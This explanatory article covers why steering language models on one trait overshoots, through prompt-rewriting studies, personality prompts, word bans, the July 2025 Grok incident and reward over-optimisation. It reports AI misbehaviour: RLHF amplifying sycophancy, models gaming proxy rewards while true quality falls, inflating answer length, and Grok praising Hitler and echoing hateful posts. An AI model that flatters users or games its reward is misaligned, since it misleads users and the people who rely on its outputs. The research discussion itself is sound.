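# Why steering a language model on one trait tends to overshoot the target

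## What does it mean for steering to overshoot?

Steering a language model means changing one trait of the text it produces while leaving the rest of its behaviour alone. A trait is any attribute of the text that someone can measure, such as its warmth, its formality or how readily it agrees with the user. The target is the level of the trait that a developer or user wants, and the dose is the strength of the intervention they use to reach it. Steering overshoots if the trait moves past its target and undershoots if the trait stops short. A side effect is an unrequested change in another trait, as when a request to make text harder to read also makes it more formal. One intervention can cause both an overshoot and a side effect, and a user who notices only that the result is "too much" may not be able to tell them apart.

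### How a language model produces text, and four ways to change it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It converts each token of the text so far into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) describes two steps inside each layer. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and a small network processes each token's numbers. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a next token, adds it to the text and runs again. The model's weights are the numbers that determine what each layer does. They come from training, and the standard first stage, according to the paper *RLP* (2025), is to predict the next word from the words before it.

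A developer can alter the text a trained model produces by changing its input, its weights or its activations. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares the common methods according to which of these they change.

The easiest method is a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before the conversation. The instructions leave the model's weights unchanged and become part of the text from which it predicts each token. The developer sets the strength of the trait by choosing words such as "slightly warm", "warm" or "extremely warm", but these words make a poor scale for intensity. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) reports that one fixed set of intensity words produced text significantly further from the desired intensities than sets selected for each attribute did.

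Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) steers a language model by changing its weights. People compare answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers the way those people would. A training algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores. The dose is the optimisation pressure, meaning how long and how strongly training pushes the model toward higher scores. Developers often track it by measuring how far the model's distribution over answers has moved from the base policy, its distribution before RLHF.

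Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but it uses examples instead of scores. The developer collects answers that show the desired trait and trains the finished model to reproduce them. Here the dose is the amount of training, which developers usually count in epochs, or complete passes through the examples.

Activation steering leaves both the prompt and the weights alone and alters the activations while the model is writing. To build a steering vector for formality, a researcher can run a set of formal texts and a set of informal ones through the model, average the activations at some layer for each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space. During generation the researcher adds it back:

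new activation = old activation + α × steering vector

The multiplier α is the steering strength. Most versions of steering apply the same vector at the same strength to every token, including tokens that already fit the desired behaviour (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026, *Right Token, Right Time*).

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) cites earlier work indicating that the effects of prompting, activation steering and light forms of fine-tuning can all take the form of a low-rank update to the weights, a change confined to a few directions. But the methods' doses come in incompatible units (words, optimisation pressure, epochs, a multiplier), and none of these measures warmth or formality, so we can increase a dose without knowing how far the trait will move.

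### Measuring the three errors

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, give a way to separate the errors for the task of rewriting a text. They treat each text as a point in a space with one axis per trait. Two of their axes are reading difficulty and formality, and both come from formulas. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, an estimate of the American school grade a text suits:

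grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

The formality formula adds the percentages of nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, subtracts those of pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections, adds 100 and halves the result. The two formulas use different features of a text, so a writer can in principle lengthen the sentences without making the text more formal, and any rise in formality is not a mathematical consequence of the longer sentences.

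To make the axes comparable, Chang and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 across the middle 95 per cent of their source texts. For reading difficulty, 0 is grade 2.8 and 1 is grade 12.9. For formality, the range is 40.4 to 69.1. Texts beyond either end count as 0 or 1, which limits how large an overshoot the scale can measure.

Any rewriting request then involves three points: the source (the original text), the target and the output. The straight line from source to target is the requested movement, and the line from source to output is the observed movement. The gap between target and output is the total error, which Chang and colleagues split into a part that runs along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it:

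miscalibration = error along the requested direction ÷ length of the requested movement

orthogonality = error at right angles to the requested direction ÷ length of the observed movement

Suppose a text starts at 0.3 for reading difficulty and 0.4 for formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.5 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text at 0.6 for both. On the original scales, the text started at about grade 5.8, the user wanted grade 7.9, and the model returned grade 8.9, while the formality score rose from 51.9 to 57.6.

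The user asked for a movement of 0.2, and the output went 0.1 too far in that direction. It overshot by half the requested amount, so miscalibration is 0.1 ÷ 0.2 = 0.5. Formality also rose by 0.2, which the user didn't request, and this is the error at right angles to the requested direction. The output moved 0.3 in the requested direction and 0.2 in formality, a total distance of √(0.3² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.36, so orthogonality is 0.2 ÷ 0.36 ≈ 0.55.

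Other outputs for the same request show what the two numbers capture and what they leave out.

| Output (difficulty, formality) | Reading difficulty | Change in formality | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.6) | 0.1 too high | +0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.1 too low | none | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.6) | on target | +0.2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0.9, 0.6) | 0.4 too high | +0.2 | 2 | 0.32 |

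The first two outputs have the same miscalibration, although one overshoots and the other undershoots. Chang and colleagues define both measures so that they are never negative, which removes the sign of the error. A miscalibration of 1 could mean that the trait did not move at all or that it moved twice as far as requested. A high average miscalibration is therefore not evidence of overshoot until someone checks the direction of the errors.

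Orthogonality also needs careful reading, because it measures the side effect as a share of the total movement. A large overshoot therefore lowers it even when the side effect stays the same. Formality rises by the same amount in the first row and the last two, yet orthogonality is 0.71 for the output that hits its reading target and 0.32 for the one that far overshoots it.

When a request names several traits, overshoot on one can cancel undershoot on another in the miscalibration score. If the user in the example had also asked for formality to rise to 0.6, an output at (0.6, 0.5) would overshoot on difficulty by 0.1 and undershoot on formality by 0.1. These misses cancel along the diagonal line from source to target, so miscalibration is zero and the whole error is counted as orthogonality, even though no unrequested trait has moved. Chang and colleagues' main set of requests names three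 traits at a time, so its orthogonality scores can mix true side effects with uneven progress on the requested traits. Telling overshoot from undershoot in such cases requires looking at each trait separately.

All of this also depends on the formulas measuring what readers would recognise as difficulty or formality. To check this, the researchers had a small language model compare original texts with their rewrites, and its answers matched the formulas on about 73 per cent of pairs for each trait. That is well above chance, but a text could still overshoot on the formula and seem about right to a reader.

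### The older meaning in control engineering

Control engineers used the word "overshoot" long before anyone steered a language model. A control system measures some quantity, compares it with a chosen value (the set point) and acts on the difference, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If the radiators stay hot after the thermostat switches the heating off, the room warms past the set point and then cools back towards it. The overshoot is this temporary excess above the set point.

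Delay is a common cause of overshoot. In Nonprofit Quarterly's *places to intervene in a system*, the systems analyst Donella Meadows recalls a shower in an old London hotel whose water took at least a minute to respond to the taps. Anyone who keeps turning a tap until the water feels right will have turned it too far, and will then overcorrect.

A single steering intervention usually has no feedback loop. The developer picks a prompt or a steering strength, and it stays the same however the text turns out. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, uses the engineering term "open-loop" for steering at a constant strength. If a developer steering for formality sets the strength too high, the output stays too formal until someone lowers it. A heating system, by contrast, can overshoot for ten minutes and then settle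 at the right temperature. In engineering terms, the effect of an excessive fixed strength looks more like steady-state error, an offset that persists after the system has settled, than overshoot.

Nguyen and colleagues describe ordinary activation steering as a simple feedback controller, with the steering vector as the error signal. Whether it is one depends mostly on what counts as feedback. A researcher computes the steering vector in advance, as an average difference between two sets of example prompts, so it can't reflect whether the current answer is already formal enough.

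The engineers' meaning of overshoot applies directly to some newer methods, which monitor the answer as it develops. Eshraghi and colleagues set a desired level for an internal signal of the trait, read that signal at every token, and make steering more likely when recent tokens have fallen below that level. They warn that such feedback loops "can oscillate or drift", and they derive conditions that keep theirs stable, though the proof covers a simplified linear model of how activations respond. Nguyen and colleagues observe overshoot when they treat a model's successive layers as steps in time. Adding a term that accumulates past errors removes the lasting offset, but the internal error first overshoots zero. A further term that responds to the rate of change damps this overshoot. The overshoot is still in an internal signal, and the finished text may or may not pass its target.

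A developer who changes a model, waits for complaints and then changes it back is also running a feedback loop, but a much slower one. "Undershoot" has a separate technical sense that has little to do with steering. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois use it for a response that moves in the wrong direction before turning towards its final value.

### Why "more" is not a target

In the rewriting example, the calculation depends on the target of 0.5. If the user had a text at 0.3 and asked only for it to be harder to read, outputs at 0.31, 0.6 and 1.0 would all satisfy the request. "More" doesn't specify how much, so the only clear failures are outputs that are no harder to read than the original. People still complain, often rightly, that a model went too far, but they are comparing the output with a level they had in mind and did not state. That level can differ between users,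 so a text at 0.6 overshoots for someone who wanted 0.5 and undershoots for someone who wanted 0.7.

Chang and colleagues deal with this by choosing the target first and then wording the request. Their prompts say "slightly" for changes smaller than 0.2, "much" for changes larger than 0.5, and use no modifier in between. A desired rise of 0.25 therefore produces the same wording as one of 0.45. Since no model could distinguish these targets from the prompt, the researchers score targets and outputs in the same broad bands. They still expect some miscalibration, because a model may not use the same cutoffs for "slightly" and "much". Part of any miss under these prompts will therefore come from the wording.

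A target level can be simple to state. For robot movements, *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control* replaces "higher" with twice the initial height, so the error at any moment is the desired height minus the current height. The target also has to be attainable, since a text already at the top of an informality scale can't score any higher.

Traits such as sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, have no formula like the one for school grades. In *Persona Dosing*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100, and they set their targets on that scale. They stress that a steering coefficient "has no intrinsic behavioral meaning", and the coefficient they needed for the same target varied with the trait and the version of their method. With one version on the model Qwen3-8B, a target of 60 required a coefficient of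 1.22 for the trait they label evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination (making things up). An earlier version needed 1.49 for the same level of sycophancy. They find these coefficients by first measuring a dose–response curve, which plots the level of the trait against the coefficient.

When target levels are set in advance, we can measure both the size and the direction of a miss. Jin and colleagues set target sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for the earlier version, and on questions they had not used for calibration, it averaged 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. The first three averages were about 3 to 7 points too low, and the fourth was half a point too high. Each average covers ten answers to each of ten questions, so individual answers can score well above or below the target even when the average is close to it.

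## How accurately do models follow a prompt that asks for more or less of a trait?

Chang and colleagues tested this by asking models to rewrite texts. They took 64 texts from news stories, Reddit posts, English novels and television recaps, and chose 32 targets for each, which gave 2,048 requests. They used formulas to score every text on four traits: reading difficulty, formality, length and variety of vocabulary. Each request covered three of the traits, with a target for each that was between 0.1 and 0.7 away from the source text's score. The prompts used "slightly" and "much" to indicate the size of each change, and included an instruction not to change anything else.

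### How far the rewrites missed

For Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the median steering error (the total gap between target and output) was 0.452, while choosing trait levels at random gave 0.770. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did slightly better than Llama, at 0.429. Returning every text unchanged would leave an average error of about 0.65, given how the researchers drew their targets and ignoring their rounding into bands. Llama's rewrites therefore closed only about a third of the gap between the original texts and the targets.

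Larger models were better at moving the right distance. Median miscalibration, the error along the requested direction, fell from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.353 for Llama-3.3-70B. Chang and colleagues think values like these may be acceptable, given how vague the modifiers are. Orthogonality, the share of the movement at right angles to the request, improved less, from a median of 0.816 for Llama-3-8B to 0.718 for Llama-3.3-70B. Some of this sideways movement, though, comes from uneven progress on the three requested traits.

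When a request mentioned reading difficulty but not formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make the text more formal anyway, especially if the source was informal and easy to read. This side effect helps when the user wants both traits to rise and hurts when they want one up and the other down. Median steering error was 0.404 for requests to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.535 for requests to move them in opposite directions. The largest GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen models in the study showed the same pattern.

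One rewrite by Llama-3.1-8B missed both of its targets badly. The prompt asked it to make a Reddit post about a farewell party "more formal, and easier to read", and it changed "past midnight" to "subsequent to the stroke of midnight". Formality rose by 0.79, from 0.029 to 0.821, although "more formal" without a modifier stood for a change of 0.2 to 0.5. The post also became harder to read, going from grade 6.0 to grade 13.2.

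Better prompts helped a little. Chang and colleagues tried asking the model to propose specific edits first, giving it concrete instructions, such as to combine short sentences, and stating the desired levels on a scale of 1 to 10. The best reported change for Llama-3.1-8B was to add concrete instructions and drop the order not to change anything else, which cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Side effects remained severe under every prompt. Generating many rewrites and keeping the best one, or training the model on the steering error itself, reduced the total error further.

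The models in these tests date from 2024 and 2025. Since miscalibration was lower in larger and newer models, current models may well come closer to the requested level of a trait. Orthogonality improved more slowly, so there is less reason to expect that side effects have gone away.

### Did the models go too far or not far enough?

Chang and colleagues introduce miscalibration as the problem of models overshooting requests, but their score doesn't distinguish overshooting from undershooting, and they don't report how many errors were overshoots in either the paper or its appendix. The best clues come from a second test, in which Llama-3.1-8B received 1,024 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality. Its mean miscalibration was 0.986, which could mean that the requested trait barely changed or that it changed about twice as much as requested.

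Most of the evidence here points to undershoot. The model returned the source text unchanged in 135 cases (13.2 per cent), including a news story about a talent-show judge that it had been prompted to make "much more informal". Exact copies each score 1, but they can't explain the average alone, because the other 889 rewrites must also have averaged about 0.98. Those rewrites seem to have stayed close to their sources too. The appendix describes "no movement on many source texts", and the overlap in wording between sources and outputs was 0.864, where 1 means identical. Doubling the requested change would normally take heavier editing.

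The instruction to leave everything else alone probably contributed, because a model can follow it perfectly by changing nothing. In the main test, miscalibration fell when the researchers removed that instruction, which fits this explanation. It is still unclear whether the larger models mostly overshot or undershot. Llama-3.3-70B's median miss of 0.353 could come mostly from either one, or equally from both.

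### Nine levels of personality

Personality prompts offer a finer scale than "slightly" and "much". In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) tested psychology's "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. They collected 104 adjectives that mark the low or high end of a trait, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion. They then added qualifiers like "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to write prompts for nine levels of each trait. The model rated 300 statements about itself, which gave a score from 1 to 5 on every trait.

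For 11 of the 12 models, the prompted level and the score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80, so scores generally rose with the prompted level. However, a rank correlation measures only how well the order of the scores matches the order of the levels. A model whose score jumped from 2 to 4.5 between two neighbouring levels and barely moved elsewhere could still have a high correlation. Serapio-García and colleagues did not assign a correct score to "a bit extraverted", so their results can't show whether the middle levels overshot.

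The ends of the scale are more informative. "Extremely" implies a score near 1 or 5, so moving from one end to the other should shift the score by about 4 points. The average shift was 3.67 points for Flan-PaLM 540B, a large Google model, and only 0.78 for the much smaller Mistral 7B Instruct. The small models clearly undershot, but scores can't go below 1 or above 5, so this comparison couldn't have revealed an overshoot.

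Control weakened when the prompt set all five traits at once. The small Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness score rose from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt went from asking for extremely low to extremely high agreeableness and set no other trait. The score rose only from 2.88 to 3.52 when the prompt also set the other four traits to extremes. In the single-trait prompts, the unmentioned traits stayed fairly stable, although conscientiousness and neuroticism shifted more than the rest. These side effects look milder than those in the rewriting test, perhaps because each questionnaire item concerns one trait, while one change of wording can alter both the difficulty and the formality of a text.

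A model may also describe itself differently from how it writes. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a mismatch between models' self-reports and their behaviour. To check for this, Serapio-García and colleagues had four of the models write social media posts under the same prompts, then used a separate tool to rate the personality in the posts. The average rank correlation between prompted and rated levels ranged from 0.68 to 0.82, so the posts mostly preserved the order of the prompted levels in this task.

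When researchers take a real person's trait level as the target, models' errors again tend towards the middle. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers with those of the people they were imitating. The models imitated people with average trait levels more convincingly than people with unusually low or high ones. GPT-4 was a partial exception and the only model to make convincing use of an explicit personality profile. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in several steering methods, which often gave less control as the instructions moved from what to express to exactly how to express it.

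### Raising a trait and lowering it

The same amount of prompting can move a model much further in one direction than in the other. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, put short statements such as "It's important to keep very organized and clean" into the system prompt as principles to follow, then asked yes-or-no questions about the same trait. They measured the amount of prompting by the number of statements, and the model's movement as a share of the full range from always answering against the trait to always answering in its favour.

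With one statement in the prompt, Llama-3-8B moved an average of 0.22 of the range upwards and 0.56 downwards. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini moved 0.10 up and 0.31 down. Part of this gap may be due to where the models started. A model that already gives agreeable answers 80 per cent of the time has 0.2 of the range left above it and 0.8 below. Miehling and colleagues found skewed starting points like this, and on openness Phi-3-mini was almost at one end of the scale before any steering. They also suspect that models are harder to steer in some directions even where there is room to move, but these averages don't show how much each cause contributes.

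Adding more statements generally moved the trait further, though the curves for the more advanced models flattened early, and for some models an extra statement occasionally reduced the effect. A curve that rises steeply and then flattens makes overshoot easy. If a single statement already moves a trait by half its range, a user who wants to move it by a tenth needs a weaker statement, not fewer statements.

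Miehling and colleagues also report some free-form answers. When asked whether it often started arguments, the unsteered Llama-3-8B replied that it was an AI assistant without personal opinions. After being steered with one statement about ignoring other people's needs, it replied that it loved "to stir the pot". The statement described indifference, but the model answered as someone who enjoys conflict. Second and third statements added little.

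### When a persona becomes a caricature

Answers like this resemble caricature, which Miehling and colleagues mention but did not study. *CoMPosT* (2023) defines a language model's portrayal of a persona as caricature if the output makes the persona easy to identify and exaggerates its defining features beyond what a sensible response to the topic requires. Under this definition, an environmentalist who mentions the climate when asked about energy policy isn't a caricature, but one who brings it into every answer about cooking might be.

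A bargaining experiment comes closer to measuring exaggeration because it uses human behaviour as the target. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025), one player offers some coins and the other accepts or refuses. Without a persona, the models accepted nearly any offer above 20 coins, whereas people's willingness to accept rose gradually with the size of the offer. Adding traits such as a dislike of inequality generally made the models more human-like. But including too many traits could make the models overshoot, with exaggerated responses and acceptance rates below the human level.

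Longer descriptions do not always have this effect. Bhattacharyya (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more complex personas became less distinct from one another, both in the models' internal representations and in their behaviour, which is closer to undershoot. In *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025), by contrast, more detailed and realistic profiles brought the overall distribution of personality scores closer to human norms.

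These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a longer description can either reinforce a trait by repeating it or dilute it with other facts. The studies also measure different things. A simulated population can match the human average even when its members are too alike, and one persona can be exaggerated in a bargaining game even if most personas are hard to tell apart.

### Does "do not mention X" make X more likely?

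An instruction to avoid a word sets a target of zero, but it also puts the word in the prompt, so it could in principle backfire. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (2024) reports that naming a topic in the prompt makes the model more likely to mention it, even when the model is told not to. Developers do rely on such bans in practice. OpenAI, for example, told a model not to talk about goblins.

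*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025) reports a rebound of this kind. The rebound was strongest when related but distracting material followed the instruction, while simple repetition suppressed the forbidden word most. The paper traces the rebound to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Early layers suppressed the word, and certain heads in the middle layers amplified it again.

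However, a model can use a forbidden word even when the ban hasn't made that word more likely. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) separates the two cases by comparing the word's probability with and without the ban, using questions such as the capital of France with the word "Paris" forbidden. The ban had raised the word's probability in 27 per cent of the answers that broke the rule. In the other 73 per cent, it had lowered the probability too little or made no difference, so most failures were undershoots. The ban also raised the probability in 13 per cent of the answers that obeyed the rule.

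To find where the ban took effect, the researchers replaced some of the model's activations with those from a run without the ban. In the late layers, this raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 in cases where the ban had worked, and lowered it by up to 0.15 in cases where it had failed. The ban's effect in these layers therefore made the word less likely in the successful cases but more likely in the failures. The researchers do not claim that this holds for all models.

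*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) finds that banning a concept in the prompt did not make the model name it more often. The model named the concept in 48.3 per cent of outputs when the prompt simply mentioned it, 10.0 per cent when the prompt left it out, 12.3 per cent when the prompt banned something unrelated, and none when the prompt banned the concept itself. Outputs under the ban were still slightly closer in meaning to the concept than outputs from prompts that never raised it, but the difference was 0.012 on a similarity measure, small enough that a reader might never notice it.

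These results suggest that banning a word usually makes a model less likely to use it but sometimes fails, and that distracting context makes failure more likely. Describing the desired content without naming the unwanted word is probably safer, where possible.

### Grok in July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users who tag it on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and switched off the bot's text replies later that day.

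One suspected cause was a line in Grok's system prompt, which xAI publishes. A few days earlier, the company had added that responses "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided that the claims were "well substantiated". It removed the line on 8 July. If this line was the cause, the incident looks like a severe overshoot, because Grok praised Hitler when xAI had asked only for somewhat more willingness to offend, in claims that were well substantiated.

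xAI's own account, which it posted on X on 12 July, gave a different cause. Late on 7 July, the company wrote, a change to code upstream of the bot had accidentally added a set of deprecated instructions to the prompt, and they stayed active for 16 hours. xAI said that it had run experiments to find the lines responsible and had identified three. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and echo hateful posts in the same thread. The company said that the underlying language model was not at fault.

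The timing fits this account fairly well, since the published line was in place before the update and the worst posts came after the update. Musk's remark that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" also fits. But xAI published only the conclusions of its experiments, and it had an interest in blaming an accident rather than a deliberate change. The published line and the old instructions were both active for those 16 hours, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed or whether they reinforced each other.

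Even on xAI's account, one of the three lines asked for much the same trait as the published one, so overshoot on willingness to offend may have contributed. The instruction to match the tone of a post is different. If a thread is full of extremist posts, a bot that copies their tone is doing what it was told, and the mistake is in the instruction. xAI never stated how offensive it wanted Grok to be, and nobody published a comparison of Grok's replies under weaker and stronger wording. The incident is good evidence that a few lines in a system prompt can do serious damage within a day, and that a published prompt may not be the whole prompt, but it doesn't show how far a model usually moves when a developer asks for a little more of a trait.

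## Why does reward training go past the intended amount?

RLHF usually includes no instruction about how much to increase a trait, whereas a prompt can at least ask for a "slightly" warmer answer. Whether the trait stops increasing near its target depends on how the reward model's score changes as the trait increases and how strongly training optimizes for a higher score.

### From comparisons to a reward

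Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives every answer a reward, r, and predicts how often people will prefer answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The reward model predicts that two answers with equal rewards will each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 is predicted to win 73 per cent of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 2 is predicted to win 88 per cent. Developers train the reward model until these predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

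The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt wouldn't change how well the rewards fit the choices, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out. As a result, no particular reward means "warm enough". A single choice doesn't show where to stop either. A rater whose ideal warmth is 5 will prefer a 6 to a 3, but the record shows only that the rater chose the warmer answer.

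Many choices together can show where raters want a trait to stop increasing. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) bases its reward models on Clyde Coombs's ideal point model from psychology, in which people choose whichever option is closer to their ideal. Raters with an ideal of 5 will choose a 5 over both a 4 and a 6. A Bradley–Terry reward model can learn from such choices that the reward should fall above 5, because the formula doesn't restrict the reward's shape.

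Reward training can overshoot when the data cover only one side of the ideal. Suppose the ideal warmth is 5 and every answer in the training set falls below it. The warmer answer then tends to win every comparison, and a reward that peaks at 5 ranks these answers the same way as one that keeps rising with warmth. Raters could become less decisive as answers approach 5, which might give some evidence of the peak, but the reward model would have to extrapolate from that evidence to answers nobody had rated.

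### What the dose does to a trait

Developers rarely maximise the reward alone. They also penalise the model for moving away from its base policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as:

average reward − (1/β) × KL divergence from the base policy

Here β is the dose. A larger β makes it cheaper to move away from the base policy, so training pushes harder towards high rewards. (Many papers use β for the strength of the penalty instead, which reverses its meaning.) The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

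new probability of an answer = base probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 2. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it shows how the dose changes the probabilities.

Suppose the warmth of the base policy's answers, t, follows a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and the target is 5. If the reward rises by 1 for each unit of warmth, multiplying the base distribution by exp(βt) gives:

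exp(−(t − 3)²/2) × exp(βt) = constant × exp(−(t − (3 + β))²/2)

This is the same bell curve with its mean moved to 3 + β. The mean reaches the target of 5 at β = 2, but at β = 4 it reaches 7, overshooting by 2, which is as large as the requested change from 3 to 5.

Now let the reward be −(t − 5)², which is highest at the target of 5 and falls on either side. The mean becomes (3 + 10β) ÷ (1 + 2β), which is 4.6 at β = 2 and 4.78 at β = 4. The mean approaches 5 as β grows but always stays below it. Individual answers still vary, and at β = 2 about a fifth of them are above 5.

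Two other rewards lead to less extreme results:

| Reward for warmth t | Mean at β = 2 | Mean at β = 4 | Limit as β grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by 1 per unit | 5.0 | 7.0 | none |
| −(t − 5)², peak at the target | 4.6 | 4.78 | 5 |
| Rises by 1 per unit up to 5, then stays flat | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.37 |
| −(t − 7)², peak too high | 6.2 | 6.56 | 7 |

Whether extra pressure causes an overshoot therefore depends on the shape of the reward. If the reward always rises with the trait, the developer has to stop training at the right moment. If it peaks at the target, the average stays close to the target even under too much pressure. If it peaks above the target, the trait overshoots, but the peak limits how far. A reward that stops rising at the target also keeps the overshoot small, because the base policy rarely produces answers far above 5.

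Real models choose among a finite set of answers, so a reward that always rises has a limit in practice. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that a model fully optimised with RLHF, without a penalty to limit the optimisation, gives only the answer with the highest reward.

### True quality rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens as a language model is optimised more strongly for an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so in place of people they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. They then optimised language models to score well on the proxies, and scored the resulting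 answers with the gold model.

They applied the pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Under both methods, the proxy score continued to rise while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Gao and colleagues call this over-optimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, the change in gold score followed these formulas:

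best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constant a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly it wears off; both differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it accurately predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the damage.

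These curves measure overall quality, but a trait that goes past its target can produce the same pattern. In the warmth example, let the proxy reward be t and the gold reward be −(t − 5)². The average gold score then changes by β × (4 − β), so it rises until β = 2 and returns to its starting level at β = 4. Moving the mean by β produces a KL divergence of β²/2, so β = √2 × d. The change in gold score is then d × (5.66 − 2d), which has the same form as the best-of-n formula.

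Gao and colleagues give a similar explanation, using answer length as an example. If longer answers are always better within the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. They expected failures of this kind, outside the range of the training data, to cause most of the decline. The gold score alone can't confirm this, because it doesn't show which traits went too far.

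### What later studies changed

Researchers have since found the same rise and fall in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward comes from a written list of criteria. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around training step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy score rose to 72 per cent. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

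But optimizing an imperfect reward doesn't always make the true reward decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring one does no harm. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that for best-of-n and some related methods, the true reward follows one of four patterns as optimization pressure increases. It rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises.

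*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) found that the gold reward can also level off and stay level, even when much of the gain in proxy reward is not matched by a gain in gold reward. The unmatched share was between 41 and 66 per cent by the end of training. Sycophancy didn't grow in these experiments, because none of the reward models scored it higher. OpenAI, by contrast, partly blamed training on users' feedback for the sycophantic version of GPT-4o that it withdrew in 2025.

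Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe dose to the amount of preference data. In their model, the largest possible gain in true reward is roughly proportional to:

√(the smaller of log M and K)

Once the KL divergence that the developer allows exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons, more pressure can't add much true reward and may start to exploit the proxy's errors. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises log M by only 2.3, so it justifies only a little more pressure. In experiments with M from 600 to 300,000, the best gold scores closely followed √log M. These experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct calculation of the exponential formula, so the result still needs checking in full training runs and with human raters.

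Fresh comparisons can also help. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) finds that over-optimisation shrinks when developers retrain the reward model over several rounds, though the gains start to level off after three. This fits the ideal point account, since a model that has become too warm produces answers above the target, which raters can then mark down. Larger reward models also tend to help, but *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that a version saved partway through a reward model's training can guide a language model better than a later one.

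### Answer length

Length is the best-documented trait that reward training inflates, partly because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences. Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT (open-ended questions), from 59 to 94 on RLCD (dialogue), and from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange (technical questions).

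To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Factors other than length accounted for only 2 per cent of the total gain on WebGPT, 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange.

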